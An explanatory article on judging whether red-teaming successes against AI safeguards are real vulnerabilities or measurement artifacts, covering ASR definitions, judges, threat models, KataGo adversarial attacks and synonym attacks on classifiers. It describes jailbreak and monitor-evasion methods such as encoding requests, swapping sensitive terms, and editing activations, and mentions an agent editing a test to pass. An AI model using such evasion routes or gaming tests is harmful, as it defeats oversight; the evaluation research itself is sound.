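# Telling real vulnerabilities from off-distribution artifacts in red-teaming results

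## What can go wrong between an attack and a reported success?

Red teaming tests a safeguard by deliberately trying to defeat it. In AI, a safeguard is anything meant to keep people from misusing a system, or to keep the system from misbehaving unnoticed. Red teamers traditionally reported examples, such as an input that got a chatbot to write something it should have declined to write. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes how they increasingly report a percentage as well. This is usually an attack success rate (ASR), the share of the attacker's goals, or in some papers of the attacker's attempts, that a judge scored as successful. The judge may be a person, a simple rule or another AI model. Companies and researchers cite these rates to argue that one model is safer than another, or that a new attack beats older ones.

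A high attack success rate (ASR) can mean that the safeguard failed. It can also result from altered inputs that no longer contain a harmful request, useless outputs scored as successes, a scoring tool that misclassifies strange text, or lenient rules for counting successes.

### The safeguards

Trained refusal is part of the model itself. During training, the developer rewards the model for declining certain requests, so a chatbot asked to write fifty fake customer reviews of a restaurant will refuse. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent.

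A monitor is a system that reads a model's inputs, outputs or internal activity and flags what looks harmful. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes one that guards the company's Claude models. A lightweight probe screens all traffic by reading the numbers the model computes while producing its answer, and sends whatever looks suspicious to a stronger classifier that considers the question and answer together. Such a monitor has to allow college chemistry homework while blocking requests for help making the most tightly controlled chemicals. Other monitors watch AI agents at work and might flag a coding assistant that edits a test so that its own faulty program passes.

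A detector sorts content into categories, like a tool a teacher uses to label essays as AI-written or human-written. Someone attacking a detector wants it to give the wrong label, and the attack doesn't have to involve a harmful request. For example, the attacker might reword an AI-written essay until the tool labels it human-written.

### One test from start to finish

Suppose a red teamer wants to know whether some rewording will get fake reviews out of the chatbot that refuses to write them.

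The test begins with a goal, which is one thing the attacker wants, written as a plain request. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), a test suite from a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, uses 264 goals, 24 for each of eleven kinds of hazard. Maple, Yucel and colleagues kept requests that had drawn an unsafe reply from at least two of twelve screening models, ranked them by how many of the models had replied safely, and had two people pick 24 from the top 75 in each category. This method favors requests that can produce harm but that most models still handle well, since an attack can only break a safeguard that was working. This step can go wrong if the request was never harmful. In a published set of supposedly harmful prompts, for example, Chouldechova and colleagues found a question about how the subscription model of adult websites works.

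Next the red teamer alters the request, for instance by putting it into a story, translating it, encoding it or adding text at the end. Chouldechova and colleagues treat the alteration as a function that turns a base prompt P into a new prompt P′, with "leave it unchanged" as a special case. P′ may no longer be a request for the same thing as P, as when a few rounds of paraphrase turn the request for fake reviews into a request for honest ones. A fidelity check tests whether the altered input keeps the meaning and usefulness of the original.

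The safeguard then responds to the attack. The chatbot refuses or doesn't, and a monitor, if there is one, scores the exchange above or below its alarm threshold. The result also depends on settings such as the operator's standing instructions to the model and the amount of randomness in its choice of words, so the test is of a model in a particular configuration. If the safeguard fails, the researcher may credit one particular trick when the cause was a strangeness that any garbled input would share.

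If nothing stops the attack, the model produces an output. That output may contain no refusal and still be useless to the attacker. For example, it might only repeat the request in other words, or it might be a review that trails off into nonsense.

A judge scores the model's reply to the attack. The crudest judge is a list of phrases such as "I cannot", and any reply that contains none of them counts as a success. The MLCommons judge rates a reply from 0 to 2 on whether it treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable, and from 0 to 2 on whether it gives practical help. For most hazards, a 2 on either scale makes the reply a violation. These two judges define success differently. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) points out that this is true of judges in general, so one may accept a reply that another rejects, even when the attack and reply are the same. Chouldechova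 and colleagues therefore distinguish the true criterion s, which an ideal expert would apply, from the judge J, which stands in for that expert. The score is wrong wherever J departs from s.

Last, the researcher combines the scores. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write out a common rule, under which a goal counts as achieved if any of the attempts at it passes the judge:

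ASR = (goals with at least one passing attempt) ÷ (all goals tested)

Maple and colleagues use the same name for a different fraction, the number of harmful replies divided by all replies to attack prompts. If an attack is tried twenty times on each of ten goals, and succeeds once on five of them and never on the rest, the share of goals achieved is 50% and the share of harmful replies is 2.5%. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees only the larger one may attribute to the attack's strength what was due to repeated attempts.

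Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, divide this process into data sets, attack algorithms and evaluation, and find sources of noise and bias in each. The resulting errors can understate a model's vulnerability as well as overstate it. For example, a judge can miss a harmful reply because it opens with an apology, and a badly built attack can make a weak safeguard look strong.

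### Unusual for which component?

Many explanations of a doubtful result call the input "off-distribution", meaning that it is unlike the data used to train, tune or validate some component. The term is not very informative unless the component is specified, because the components of a test learned from different data. The model has seen an enormous range of text, but a much smaller range of examples of what to refuse. Anthropic trained its first classifiers on synthetic data generated from written rules about what to allow. Judges learn mostly from English, as Beyer and colleagues note.

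Suppose the red teamer translates the review request into a language with little presence online. The chatbot may know the language well enough to write the fake reviews even though its refusal training hardly covered it, in which case the evasion is real. Or it may barely know the language and produce something harmless or senseless, for reasons unrelated to safety. Maple and colleagues describe a capability threshold of this kind for attacks that require the model to decode an altered instruction. A model below the threshold fails to understand the instruction, while the attack works on a model above it unless safety training covers the altered form. An attack on trained refusal therefore needs an input that is unfamiliar enough to avoid refusal but familiar enough for the same network to act on.

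When a monitor is used, the model has to understand the request and a separate system has to detect that it is harmful. The model may give a useful answer to a disguised request that the monitor, often smaller and more narrowly trained, fails to flag. A more mundane possibility is that the monitor's scores shift for all unusual text, so a threshold chosen on ordinary traffic no longer fits.

When a chatbot's reply is unusual only for the judge, a judging error affects the reported result but doesn't change what the chatbot wrote. Replies can easily become unusual for the judge because attacks and defences both change what they look like, and Beyer and colleagues warn that they may then fall far outside the judge's training data. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) also lists differences between target models and the complexity of the behaviour being judged as sources of this mismatch.

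The same flaw in a safety judge can be a measurement error or a vulnerability, depending on how the judge is used. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) points out that judges built on language models are used for benchmarking, for automated red teaming and as live guardrails. If a classifier misreads harmful rhymed text as harmless, it distorts the results of an experiment, but as a product's guardrail it lets the harmful text through.

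An evasion can also use ordinary-looking text. Anthropic's testers got models to replace sensitive terms with innocuous ones, so a classifier that checked only the output was processing ordinary prose. In such a case, the answer is odd only in relation to the question. Anthropic's remedy was a classifier that checks the input as well.

After an attack, it can be hard to tell which component was at fault. Some systems in the MLCommons benchmark gave fewer harmful replies under attack than to the unaltered requests. Maple and colleagues list several possible explanations: the system failed to interpret the altered prompt, the judge failed to decode the reply, or the system recognised the attack by its form and refused. Only the refusal is a working safeguard, but the score is the same in all three cases.

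### Three verdicts

A reported success can turn out to be a targeted vulnerability, a case of general fragility or a measurement artifact.

A targeted vulnerability is a real failure that depends on the feature the attack exploits. Suppose the chatbot writes the fake reviews when the request comes as dialogue in a play, but still refuses when it comes in other formats that are just as long and odd. Then the theatrical frame is causing the failure, and the developer knows what to repair.

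General fragility is also a real failure, but many unusual inputs trigger it, including the attack under study. The chatbot gives in to the play, but it also gives in when someone scatters capital letters through the request or pastes a recipe in front of it. An attacker can exploit this at least as easily as a specific weakness, since it takes less skill. However, the researcher is wrong to attribute the failure to the play in particular, and training the chatbot to be wary of plays would leave the recipe route open.

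A measurement artifact is an apparent evasion caused by how the test was built or scored, or how its results were counted. For example, the chatbot writes an honest review or a page of stage directions, and the test counts the response as a successful attack. The attacker has gained nothing, and a developer who tries to fix the supposed vulnerability will be training against errors in the test.

Researchers need a confound control to separate the targeted case from the general one. This is a comparison run that shares the attack's side effects but lacks its supposed cause. For the play, the control might put the same request in another long, unfamiliar format that isn't a drama. To catch artifacts, researchers can run a fidelity check, check whether the output is useful, and test the judge.

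Each verdict applies to an individual success, so a single attack success rate (ASR) can include successes with different verdicts. In a reported ASR of 60%, for example, 25 points might depend on the trick, 20 might have occurred with any odd formatting, and 15 might come from misread replies. It would be wrong to call that whole result either "real" or "spurious".

Even when a failure is real, how much it matters depends on the threat model, a description of who the attacker is, what they want, what they can access and how many tries they have. It also depends on uplift, which is what the attacker gains beyond what other available tools offer. For example, a chatbot that writes fake restaurant reviews on request may be easy to break but give very little uplift, because such reviews are easy to write by hand.

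### Existence, rate and cause

Red-team reports make claims of different strength, often in the same sentence, and a check that invalidates one claim may not invalidate the others.

The claim that an attack can work is an existence claim, so one confirmed case establishes it and no number of failed attempts refutes it. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt red teaming that supports such claims from most of their criticism, because it serves as an "existence proof" and reveals problems that nobody had thought to look for. This kind of claim is also the easiest to verify, because a competent person can read the single input and output. Nguyen and colleagues add that a successful example shows a vulnerability, but not how consistently the attack works across requests and models or how much effort it takes.

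A claim that an attack works 60% of the time is incomplete without the set of goals, the number of tries, the model configuration and the judge, because the rate depends on all four. The rate is also subject to sampling error. Beyer and colleagues give the example of 75 successes on 150 prompts, where the estimate is 50% and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 58%. That interval doesn't account for chance in the model's replies or for prompts unlike those in the test.

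Chouldechova and colleagues compare the reasoning to a clinical trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment survive three years, compared with 40% of those on the old one. These figures describe the people in the trial. Concluding that other patients would fare similarly is an inference that needs a statistical argument, and calling the new treatment superior is an evaluation that also depends on side effects and perhaps cost. Similarly, success rates of 65% and 40% for two jailbreaks describe the results of the tests, but they aren't enough to conclude that the jailbreaks would perform similarly in other cases or that one is better.

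The claim that an attack works because of its theatrical frame is causal, so it needs a comparison in which only the frame changes. Such a comparison is hard to arrange. In one follow-up experiment, Nguyen and colleagues cut an attack from five separate searches to one, which also reduced the number of replies the attack could draw. They say the experiment tests the combined change and cannot isolate the effect of the reply limit. They also caution that the target models differ in design, training and settings all at once, so a higher success rate against one model doesn't show why it is weaker.

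The three verdicts affect these claims differently. If a success turns out to be an artifact, it no longer counts and the success rate falls. If no other success survives inspection, the existence claim fails too. A verdict of general fragility overturns only the causal claim. That claim may be the least important of the three to someone deciding whether to release a model, but it is the most important to someone trying to repair it.

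## When is a failure on strange inputs still a real vulnerability?

A developer may say that a successful jailbreak hardly matters because the input was off-distribution, meaning that nobody writes to a chatbot that way. For many products this is fair. For example, a company that tests a spelling checker on letters written in English doesn't promise that it will work on Welsh poetry.

It works less well for a safeguard, because someone is choosing the inputs in order to defeat it. Ordinary testing estimates the average error over p, the mix of inputs that users happen to send:

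average error = E<sub>x∼p</sub>[error(x)]

An attacker looks for the worst input in A, the set of inputs they are able to send:

worst-case error = max<sub>x∈A</sub> error(x)

A failure on a rare input barely affects a safeguard's average performance, but it can determine the worst case on its own. If a monitor misses one harmful request in ten thousand, an attacker who finds that request can send it every time. A failure on a strange input can therefore be dismissed only if the threat model excludes that input or the attacker gains nothing from the error.

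### What real attackers send

Researchers debated this question about image classifiers before they debated it about chatbots. They had found that they could make a classifier mislabel a photograph by changing its pixels too slightly for people to notice. Many papers then proposed defences and presented them as security work. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) examined the assumptions behind that work in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. Well over fifty papers assumed that the attacker received a randomly drawn image and could change it only within a set limit. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers had to make undetectable changes, but could not find a compelling example.

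The attackers they did find had more freedom, because none of them needed an input that resembled the defender's training data. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past software that recognises the broadcast, but viewers will put up with obvious cropping as long as they can follow the fight. Spammers compose an image from scratch, and it only has to carry the advertisement. A malware author can rewrite a program in any way that leaves it working. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face can show the camera anything.

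Gilmer and colleagues criticised attacks that nobody would bother to carry out. A popular example was a stop sign subtly altered so that a self-driving car would misread it. An attacker who wants to cause a crash could knock the sign over instead, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. The car already has to cope with missing signs, since some blow down in the wind. A laboratory attack may therefore reveal a real error in a classifier without adding much to what an attacker can already do.

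Whether the attacker or the defender moves first also matters. If the attacker commits to a fixed method, the defender can train on examples of it, and those inputs are then no longer off-distribution. An attacker who moves second can study the finished defence and adapt to it, so the defender has no fixed set of strange inputs to collect.

### Why a chatbot can follow a request it has not learned to refuse

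The standard account of why chatbots fail on strange inputs comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023). Safety training is much narrower than a model's general training, so the model has abilities that safety training never covered. On some inputs, the model's ability to follow instructions carries over but its tendency to refuse does not, which Wei and colleagues call mismatched generalization. They distinguish it from competing objectives, where a prompt makes the model's training to be helpful conflict with its training to be safe.

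Wei and colleagues' clearest example used a common encoding that makes text look like a random string of characters. Large models had learned the encoding from their general training, but their safety training probably included no harmful requests written in it. GPT-4 answered encoded requests for several kinds of harmful material. When the researchers varied the attack, encoding the request mattered more than asking for an encoded answer, and doing both worked best by far.

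Wei and colleagues' stated threat model was an attacker who could use a chat interface and adapt to the model's replies, but could not see the weights, change the operator's standing instructions or edit the earlier conversation. Attacks built on the two ideas succeeded on more than 96% of the prompts they tested against leading models of early 2023, including all 32 prompts drawn from the developers' own red teaming. Those rates are out of date, but the scoring method is still instructive. It had a separate category for replies that were off topic or showed that the model had not understood, so a garbled prompt that only confused the model did not count as a success. The scoring did not grade the quality of on-topic answers, although Wei and colleagues report that these often looked informative and accurate.

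The attacks' success is good evidence that the gap exists, but weaker evidence about its cause, because the developers' safety training data was not public. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes this explanation as a prominent hypothesis and says the reasons for such failures are poorly understood. More recently, *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tested the explanation with compound attacks, which combine techniques that a model can resist individually.

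If the account is right, a failure can't be dismissed because the input was off-distribution, since the vulnerability is that safety training doesn't cover such inputs. Wei and colleagues argue that larger models may even be more vulnerable, because they acquire more abilities for safety training to cover. They conclude that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

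### The dispute over KataGo

The longest public argument about whether a failure on strange inputs was a real vulnerability concerned the board game Go. Two players take turns placing stones to surround territory, and a player captures enemy stones by surrounding them completely. The game ends when both players pass, one after the other. KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program at the time, uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who is winning, and a search to look ahead. The number of "visits" is roughly how many positions it examines per move. With no search, KataGo plays like a top-100 European professional, and with a few thousand visits it plays far better than any human.

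In *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo. The program could query KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights, and in play it could only make legal moves. Earlier attacks on game-playing systems had mostly tampered with what the victim observed, which Wang and colleagues avoided because a real opponent often can't do that. Human amateurs easily beat the program, which ruled out the possibility that it had simply become a better Go player.

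The pass attack won more than 99% of games against KataGo playing without search. The attacking program secured one corner, let KataGo take the rest of the board, and scattered a few weak stones inside KataGo's area. KataGo, apparently far ahead, then passed, and the attacker ended the game by passing too. Two human players would have agreed that the scattered stones were dead and removed them, giving KataGo an easy win. But the experiment used a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules, which a computer can score automatically. Under these rules, the stones stayed on the board and KataGo got no credit for the territory around them.

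Go players immediately objected to *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*. One wrote in the forum thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS* that the researchers had only beaten "the server, or the ruleset". Commenters on the forum LessWrong called the result an artifact of the scoring system and suggested that KataGo and its opponent had been playing to win different games.

That last charge was wrong. KataGo receives the rules as part of its input, and the rules in the experiment were at least as common in its training as any other set. Wang and colleagues had also turned off the options that make it pass early for human opponents' convenience. Even stronger evidence is that, with a little look-ahead, KataGo detected that passing would lose and played on, which would have been unnecessary under human scoring. Some critics withdrew the charge for these reasons.

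The critics were also right that the win depended on a rule that people don't use when they play each other. The Online-Go server, where the first thread appeared, removes dead stones before scoring. They were right, too, that search defeated the attack sooner than the researchers had first reported. An early version of the paper gave a 54% win rate against KataGo with 64 visits, but a LessWrong commenter relayed that KataGo's developer could not reproduce the losing passes with even a tiny amount of search. In the final version, the attack won 87.8% of games at 8 visits, using a compute-intensive exact simulation of KataGo, and 8% at 16. After a hand-written patch stopped KataGo from passing too early, the attacker lost all 1,600 games.

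Wang and colleagues conjectured that KataGo misjudged the positions in which it passed too early because they were so unlike its training games. A critic on LessWrong agreed and concluded that nothing was wrong with the training. They disagreed about whether the strangeness of the positions excused the failure. It did for someone playing an ordinary game under human rules, since the opponent gains nothing, but not for someone entering KataGo's bare network in a tournament with automatic scoring. A former moderator of the Online-Go server also recalled a cheat who had found a way to make a bot pass too early and had exploited it from several accounts.

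### An attack that did not need the scoring rule

Wang and colleagues then trained a new attacker against the patched KataGo, and it found a different attack, called the cyclic attack. The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo evaluates the ring as almost impossible to capture, and often predicts victory with over 99% confidence until about a move before the capture. The win doesn't depend on a scoring technicality, because captured stones come off the board under any rules.

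The win rates held up against search as well:

| KataGo's search per move | Cyclic attack's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,048 |
| 4,096 visits | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

The games with up to 4,096 visits were against the patched KataGo, so the cyclic attack might have been exploiting the patch. Another attacker had learned to do this by steering the patched program into positions where the right move was to pass, which the patch forbade, and that attacker lost to the unpatched program. Wang and colleagues therefore also ran the cyclic attack against the unpatched program at 4,096 visits, and it won 97.3% of 1,000 games.

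People could also carry out the attack. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, learned the strategy from the game records and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot on a public server without a computer's help. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine free moves at the start. The trained attacker won about 6% of its games against Leela Zero and 4% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs it had never practised against. Those rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat these programs.

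One LessWrong commenter wrote that KataGo's "very serious blunder" against the cyclic attack answered the concern about winning on a technicality. Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023), discussing their own attacks in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, likewise call the pass attack less impressive and the cyclic attack the "true" one. They still defend the pass attack as a finding about machine learning, arguing that KataGo's safety under human rules was largely a lucky coincidence.

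### Making the strange input familiar

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its training games from cyclic positions, which should help if the weakness came from a lack of such positions in training. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a new network using only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved networks, and it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits with a slightly different version of the same attack.

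Tseng, McLean and colleagues followed this contest for another year in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The December 2023 network lost 65% of games to a newly trained cyclic attacker at 4,096 visits, but only 27% at 65,536, according to *Beyond the Board*, an article from the research group FAR.AI. KataGo's developer also added examples of that attack to the training. Another attacker beat the May 2024 network in 56% of games at 65,536 visits.

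Tseng and colleagues also tried a more thorough defence, in which attacker and defender took turns training for nine rounds. The final defender beat every earlier attacker. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's compute, then won 81% of games against it at 512 visits, again by capturing a ring. These rings differ in ways that are trivial to a human, but what the program learned about one did not reliably carry over to the next.

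In the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, KataGo's developer reported seeing the same misjudgement in other Go programs and suspected that it came from their convolutional networks, which pass information across the board one step at a time. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a professional-level program that used a vision transformer instead, and cyclic attacks beat it too. They think a likelier cause is self-play, in which a program practises only against copies of itself.

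With the defences in place, later attackers needed more compute for each gain in win rate, and they lost more games to heavy search than before. A threat model that limits the attacker's budget could therefore count a later network as safe but not an earlier one. But the developer could not solve the problem by treating each failure as an isolated gap in the training data, because each time the network became familiar with the known positions, an attacker who could keep querying it found similar ones that worked.

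### Four tests

The Go dispute suggests four questions to ask about any failure on a strange input. Can the attacker send that input? Does the result serve the attacker's goal? Would the attack still succeed if the scoring rules were fairly changed? Does the attack work on the system people use?

The first two depend on the threat model, which Chouldechova and colleagues write as a triple:

M = (s, D, C)

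Here s is the true criterion for success, D is the distribution of goals the attacker might have, and C is the set of conditions, including the attacker's access, information and resources. Whether the attacker can send an input depends on C, and whether they gain from the result depends on s and D. A researcher who leaves any of these unstated has no principled way to answer someone who calls the input unrealistic.

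Changing the scoring rules shows whether an attack succeeds only because of how the game is scored. The change is fair if the attacker's goal and the safeguard's purpose stay the same. Scoring Go by human agreement is fair because both rule sets are meant to identify the player who controls more of the board, and the pass attack fails under it. A rule against capturing rings would be unfair because it would remove part of the game. An attack can still be a real vulnerability if it depends on a rule that is common in ordinary play. Tseng and colleagues found a "gift attack", in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and cannot recapture because of a rule against repeating a position. Most rule sets include that rule, so an opponent could rely on it in an ordinary game.

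Testing the deployed system can reverse a verdict reached by testing its parts. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that suitable controls can make a system secure even when its parts are not, and that parts that are safe individually can be vulnerable in combination. KataGo is an example of the first case, because the pass attack beat its network almost every time, but adding a little search protected it.

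Recent reviews suggest that AI red teams often skip this groundwork. Sinha and colleagues drew on a review of 99 AI red-teaming papers, none of which reported a pre-engagement stage. They recommend that teams use this stage to estimate what a system's assets are worth and how likely attackers are to exploit them. They argue that attackers go for the weakest link, whether or not it involves AI. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) object that most current work looks for flaws in individual models and overlooks how models interact with users and their surroundings. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes generative AI red teaming as fragmented and lacking standard methods, unlike cybersecurity, where teams routinely imitate particular adversaries.

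### A disguised prompt and an edit inside the model

Suppose a red teamer encodes the request for fake restaurant reviews and the chatbot writes them. Anyone with a chat window can paste in the encoded text, so even the weakest attacker worth considering could do the same. If the reply contains usable reviews, the attacker has what they wanted, even if they have to spend a few seconds decoding it. The attack should also still count as successful when, instead of counting missing refusals, the red teamer asks a competent reader whether the reviews would pass as real. If it does, the failure is a real vulnerability even though ordinary customers never write in code.

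The deployed product may still stop the attack even though the gap in the model's refusal training remains. Its operator might block encoded text, for example, much as the patch stopped KataGo from passing. The red teamer could then fairly report a weakness in the model but not a working attack on the product. How long the block works depends on how easily an attacker can find another disguise that the model can interpret.

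Access can also differ between customers of the same company. Wei and colleagues' threat model excludes attacks that rewrite the operator's standing instructions, and someone using a finished chatbot normally can't rewrite them. But a business that builds its own product on the model may write those instructions itself.

Failures caused by editing a model's internal activity are different because outside users can't make those edits. Some monitors, like Anthropic's probe, read the numbers that a model computes as it works, and a researcher with full access can overwrite those numbers partway through. Suppose that adding a certain pattern to them makes such a monitor stop flagging the request for fake reviews, while the model goes on writing them. The monitor has failed and the reviews may be excellent, but the company's servers compute the numbers, and an outside user can only send text.

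An intruder who could make the edit would probably have easier options, such as switching the monitor off. As with the knocked-over stop sign, the edit demonstrates an error but gives that attacker little new ability. The edit may also produce combinations of numbers that no text would cause. In that case, "off-distribution" is a good answer to the claim that outside users can evade the monitor.

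The experiment can still provide a lead. If the researcher finds an ordinary prompt that produces the same pattern of activity, and the monitor again fails to flag it, the failure can no longer be dismissed as an artifact of the edit, because an outside user could send that prompt. Until then, the edit shows only what would happen if the activity took that form.

Whether a failure is a real vulnerability also depends on who holds the model. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone who downloads them can edit the model's activations, and Sinha and colleagues note that the developer can't fix vulnerabilities after release. An edit that disables trained refusal is then a practical attack. An edit that fools the developer's own monitor usually matters little, because people running a private copy don't have to run the monitor. If the threat is that the model itself will misbehave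 unnoticed, the researcher has to find out whether it can produce the evasive pattern on its own.

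## Does the altered input still mean the same thing?

The encoded request for fake reviews is easy to check because anyone can decode it and recover the original wording. Most alterations can't be reversed like that. If an attacker paraphrases the request, builds a story around it or replaces its suspicious words, someone has to judge whether the new version still asks for the same thing. If it doesn't, the chatbot's answer isn't a failure.

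Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DARWIN*, build this requirement into their definition of a successful jailbreak. For an original request x, an altered version x′ and a reply y, they use two yes-or-no scores:

success = C(x, x′) × H(x, y)

C is 1 if x′ keeps the harmful intent of x, and H is 1 if y fulfils that intent. The attempt fails if either score is 0.

C is useful even though a reply can hardly fulfil the original intent if the request has lost it. A judge that only looks for refusals won't detect the loss, and an input filter produces no reply to examine. Qi and colleagues count an attack on a filter as successful when the filter labels an intent-preserving request as safe. If the rewritten request now asks for honest reviews, "safe" is the right label, but you can only tell that by comparing the two requests.

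### Synonym attacks on language classifiers

Researchers ran into this problem before chatbots were common, while attacking programs that classify text. A typical target labelled film reviews as positive or negative. The attacker replaced words in a review with supposed synonyms until the label flipped, assuming that the review's real sentiment stayed the same.

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) examined the output of two leading attacks of this type. One of them, TextFooler, changed a description of a film from "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier switched from positive to negative, which counted as a success for the attack, although many human readers would have switched too.

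Morris and colleagues asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning. They proposed an average of 4 ("agree") as the minimum for a faithful alteration. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the other attack, GeneticAttack, 2.70. Earlier studies had often asked only how similar the two passages were. Morris and colleagues avoided that wording because people may call two sentences similar when only a few words differ, even if those words reverse the meaning.

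The researchers then built a stricter version of TextFooler. It searched for substitutions in the same way, but accepted one only if the original and replacement words scored at least 0.9 on a computed measure of similarity (up from 0.5), the original and altered passages scored at least 0.98, and a grammar checker found no new errors. They chose the two similarity thresholds by testing them with human raters.

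| Test set | Meaning rating, original → stricter | Attack success, original → stricter |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 3.41 → 4.06 | 85.0% → 13.9% |
| Yelp business reviews | 3.05 → 3.94 | 93.2% → 5.3% |
| Single sentences from film reviews | 3.37 → 4.18 | 86.6% → 10.6% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | not rated | 94.5% → 7.2% |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | not rated | 95.1% → 14.8% |

The attack success rate fell by 71 to 88 percentage points, nearly all because of the limits meant to preserve meaning. When Morris and colleagues removed the word-similarity limit, the rate rose back to between 53% and 87%. Removing the grammar check raised it by less than two points on every test set.

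The 71 to 88 points of original successes may not all be artifacts, because a strict cutoff also rejects some faithful substitutions, and an average rating near 3.4 suggests a mixture of good and bad ones. The share of reviews on which TextFooler could flip the label without changing the meaning probably lies between the two columns. Both versions tried only word swaps, so a classifier that withstands the stricter attack might still fail on a careful paraphrase of the whole sentence.

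The experiment also showed that TextFooler had reported a higher success rate than GeneticAttack because it accepted worse substitutions, not because it searched better. When Morris and colleagues gave both search methods the same limits, GeneticAttack's succeeded slightly more often, with 12.0% against 10.6% under the strict limits and 95.0% against 91.1% under the loose ones, though it needed far more queries.

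People, like algorithms, have difficulty fooling a classifier without changing what the text means. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), volunteers tried to fool a sentiment classifier by changing words. When they had to keep the sentiment and sound natural, their success rate dropped to 49%. Only 58% of their successful examples preserved the original sentiment, compared with 90% of the unsuccessful ones, so they had often succeeded by changing the correct label.

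### What the 90% figure measures

In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021; not the team that attacked KataGo) applied 14 attack methods to a standard set of language tasks and filtered the results to make a benchmark. They write in the abstract that around 90% of the examples from most attacks either changed the meaning or misled human annotators as well. Their breakdown for word-level attacks doesn't support repeating this as a finding that 90% of adversarial examples fail human review.

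An example first had to fool two models besides the one it was built against. This step did not test meaning, and it removed 41% to 64% of the successful examples, depending on the task. Next, an automatic filter removed another 16% to 39% because the attack had changed more than 15% of the words. Five human annotators then labelled each remaining example, and the researchers kept it if at least four chose the original label.

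Human reviewers rejected 53% to 71% of the successful examples they saw, or 10% to 14% of all successful examples. That is a serious problem, but not the same as 90% failing. Some of the rejected examples would probably have failed review even without an attack. On unaltered sentences, the annotators' majority vote was right only 85% to 95% of the time, and an example with a split vote may have been ambiguous before it was altered.

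The filtering also let some doubtful cases through. One published example asks whether two questions about strangers who had influenced your life are equivalent, but the attack changed "influenced" to "infected" in one of them. The benchmark still labels the pair "equivalent" and marks any other answer wrong. By contrast, Wang and colleagues rated an attack based on typing errors as the most valid overall, because readers mentally correct a misspelling such as "bybble up" and recover the original meaning.

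### How a rewritten request loses its harm

Synonym attacks change words one at a time, whereas many jailbreaks have a language model rewrite the whole request, often repeatedly. Each version can be close to the previous one even as the meaning moves far from the original. "Write fifty fake customer reviews" could become "write fifty sample customer reviews", and then "show customers what a helpful review looks like". If each rewrite has a 95% chance of keeping the harmful intent, and nothing restores it once it is lost, the chance that it survives ten rewrites is 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60%. Researchers who compare each version only with the previous one will miss the accumulated change, so they need to compare it with the original.

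*HarmTransform* (2025) studies how to reword openly harmful requests less explicitly. Some of its rewrites became completely benign, and human annotators could not distinguish them from harmless text. The researchers call such samples noise and recommend excluding them from benchmarks. They measure the problem with a preservation score, the share of all rewrites that a model judges to have kept the harmful intent.

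A high preservation score can still be misleading, because a chatbot is most likely to answer the harmless rewrites. Suppose a red teamer makes 200 rewrites, of which 180 are still harmful, for a preservation score of 90%. The chatbot answers 9 of the harmful requests and 18 of the 20 harmless ones. A judge that only checks for refusals will count 27 successes, two thirds of them harmless. In the volunteers' attacks on the sentiment classifier, meaning was also lost far more often among the successes. Researchers therefore need to check whether the successful rewrites kept their meaning, rather than rely on an average over all rewrites.

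The reply can also drift from the original request. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) gives the example of a request about physical assault that drew harmful text about "assault on the internet", which earlier evaluation methods counted as a success. After checking results by hand, the researchers found that a widely used GPT-4 judging method overestimated attack success by 27% on average. They attribute this to increasingly elaborate attacks, which add noise to the replies and often take them off topic.

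Drift can also lower the measured attack success rate and make a model look safer than it is. *TROJail* (2025), which studies jailbreaks spread over several turns, measured how relevant the model's replies were to the original harmful request. Relevance rose steadily in successful conversations but not in failed ones. A judge that compares the reply with the original goal will count a drifting conversation as a failure, while a judge that accepts any harmful text may count it as a success.

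### Similarity scores

The cheapest fidelity check uses embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, arranged so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. For the lists u and v of two requests, the usual measure is cosine similarity:

similarity = (u · v) ÷ (|u| |v|)

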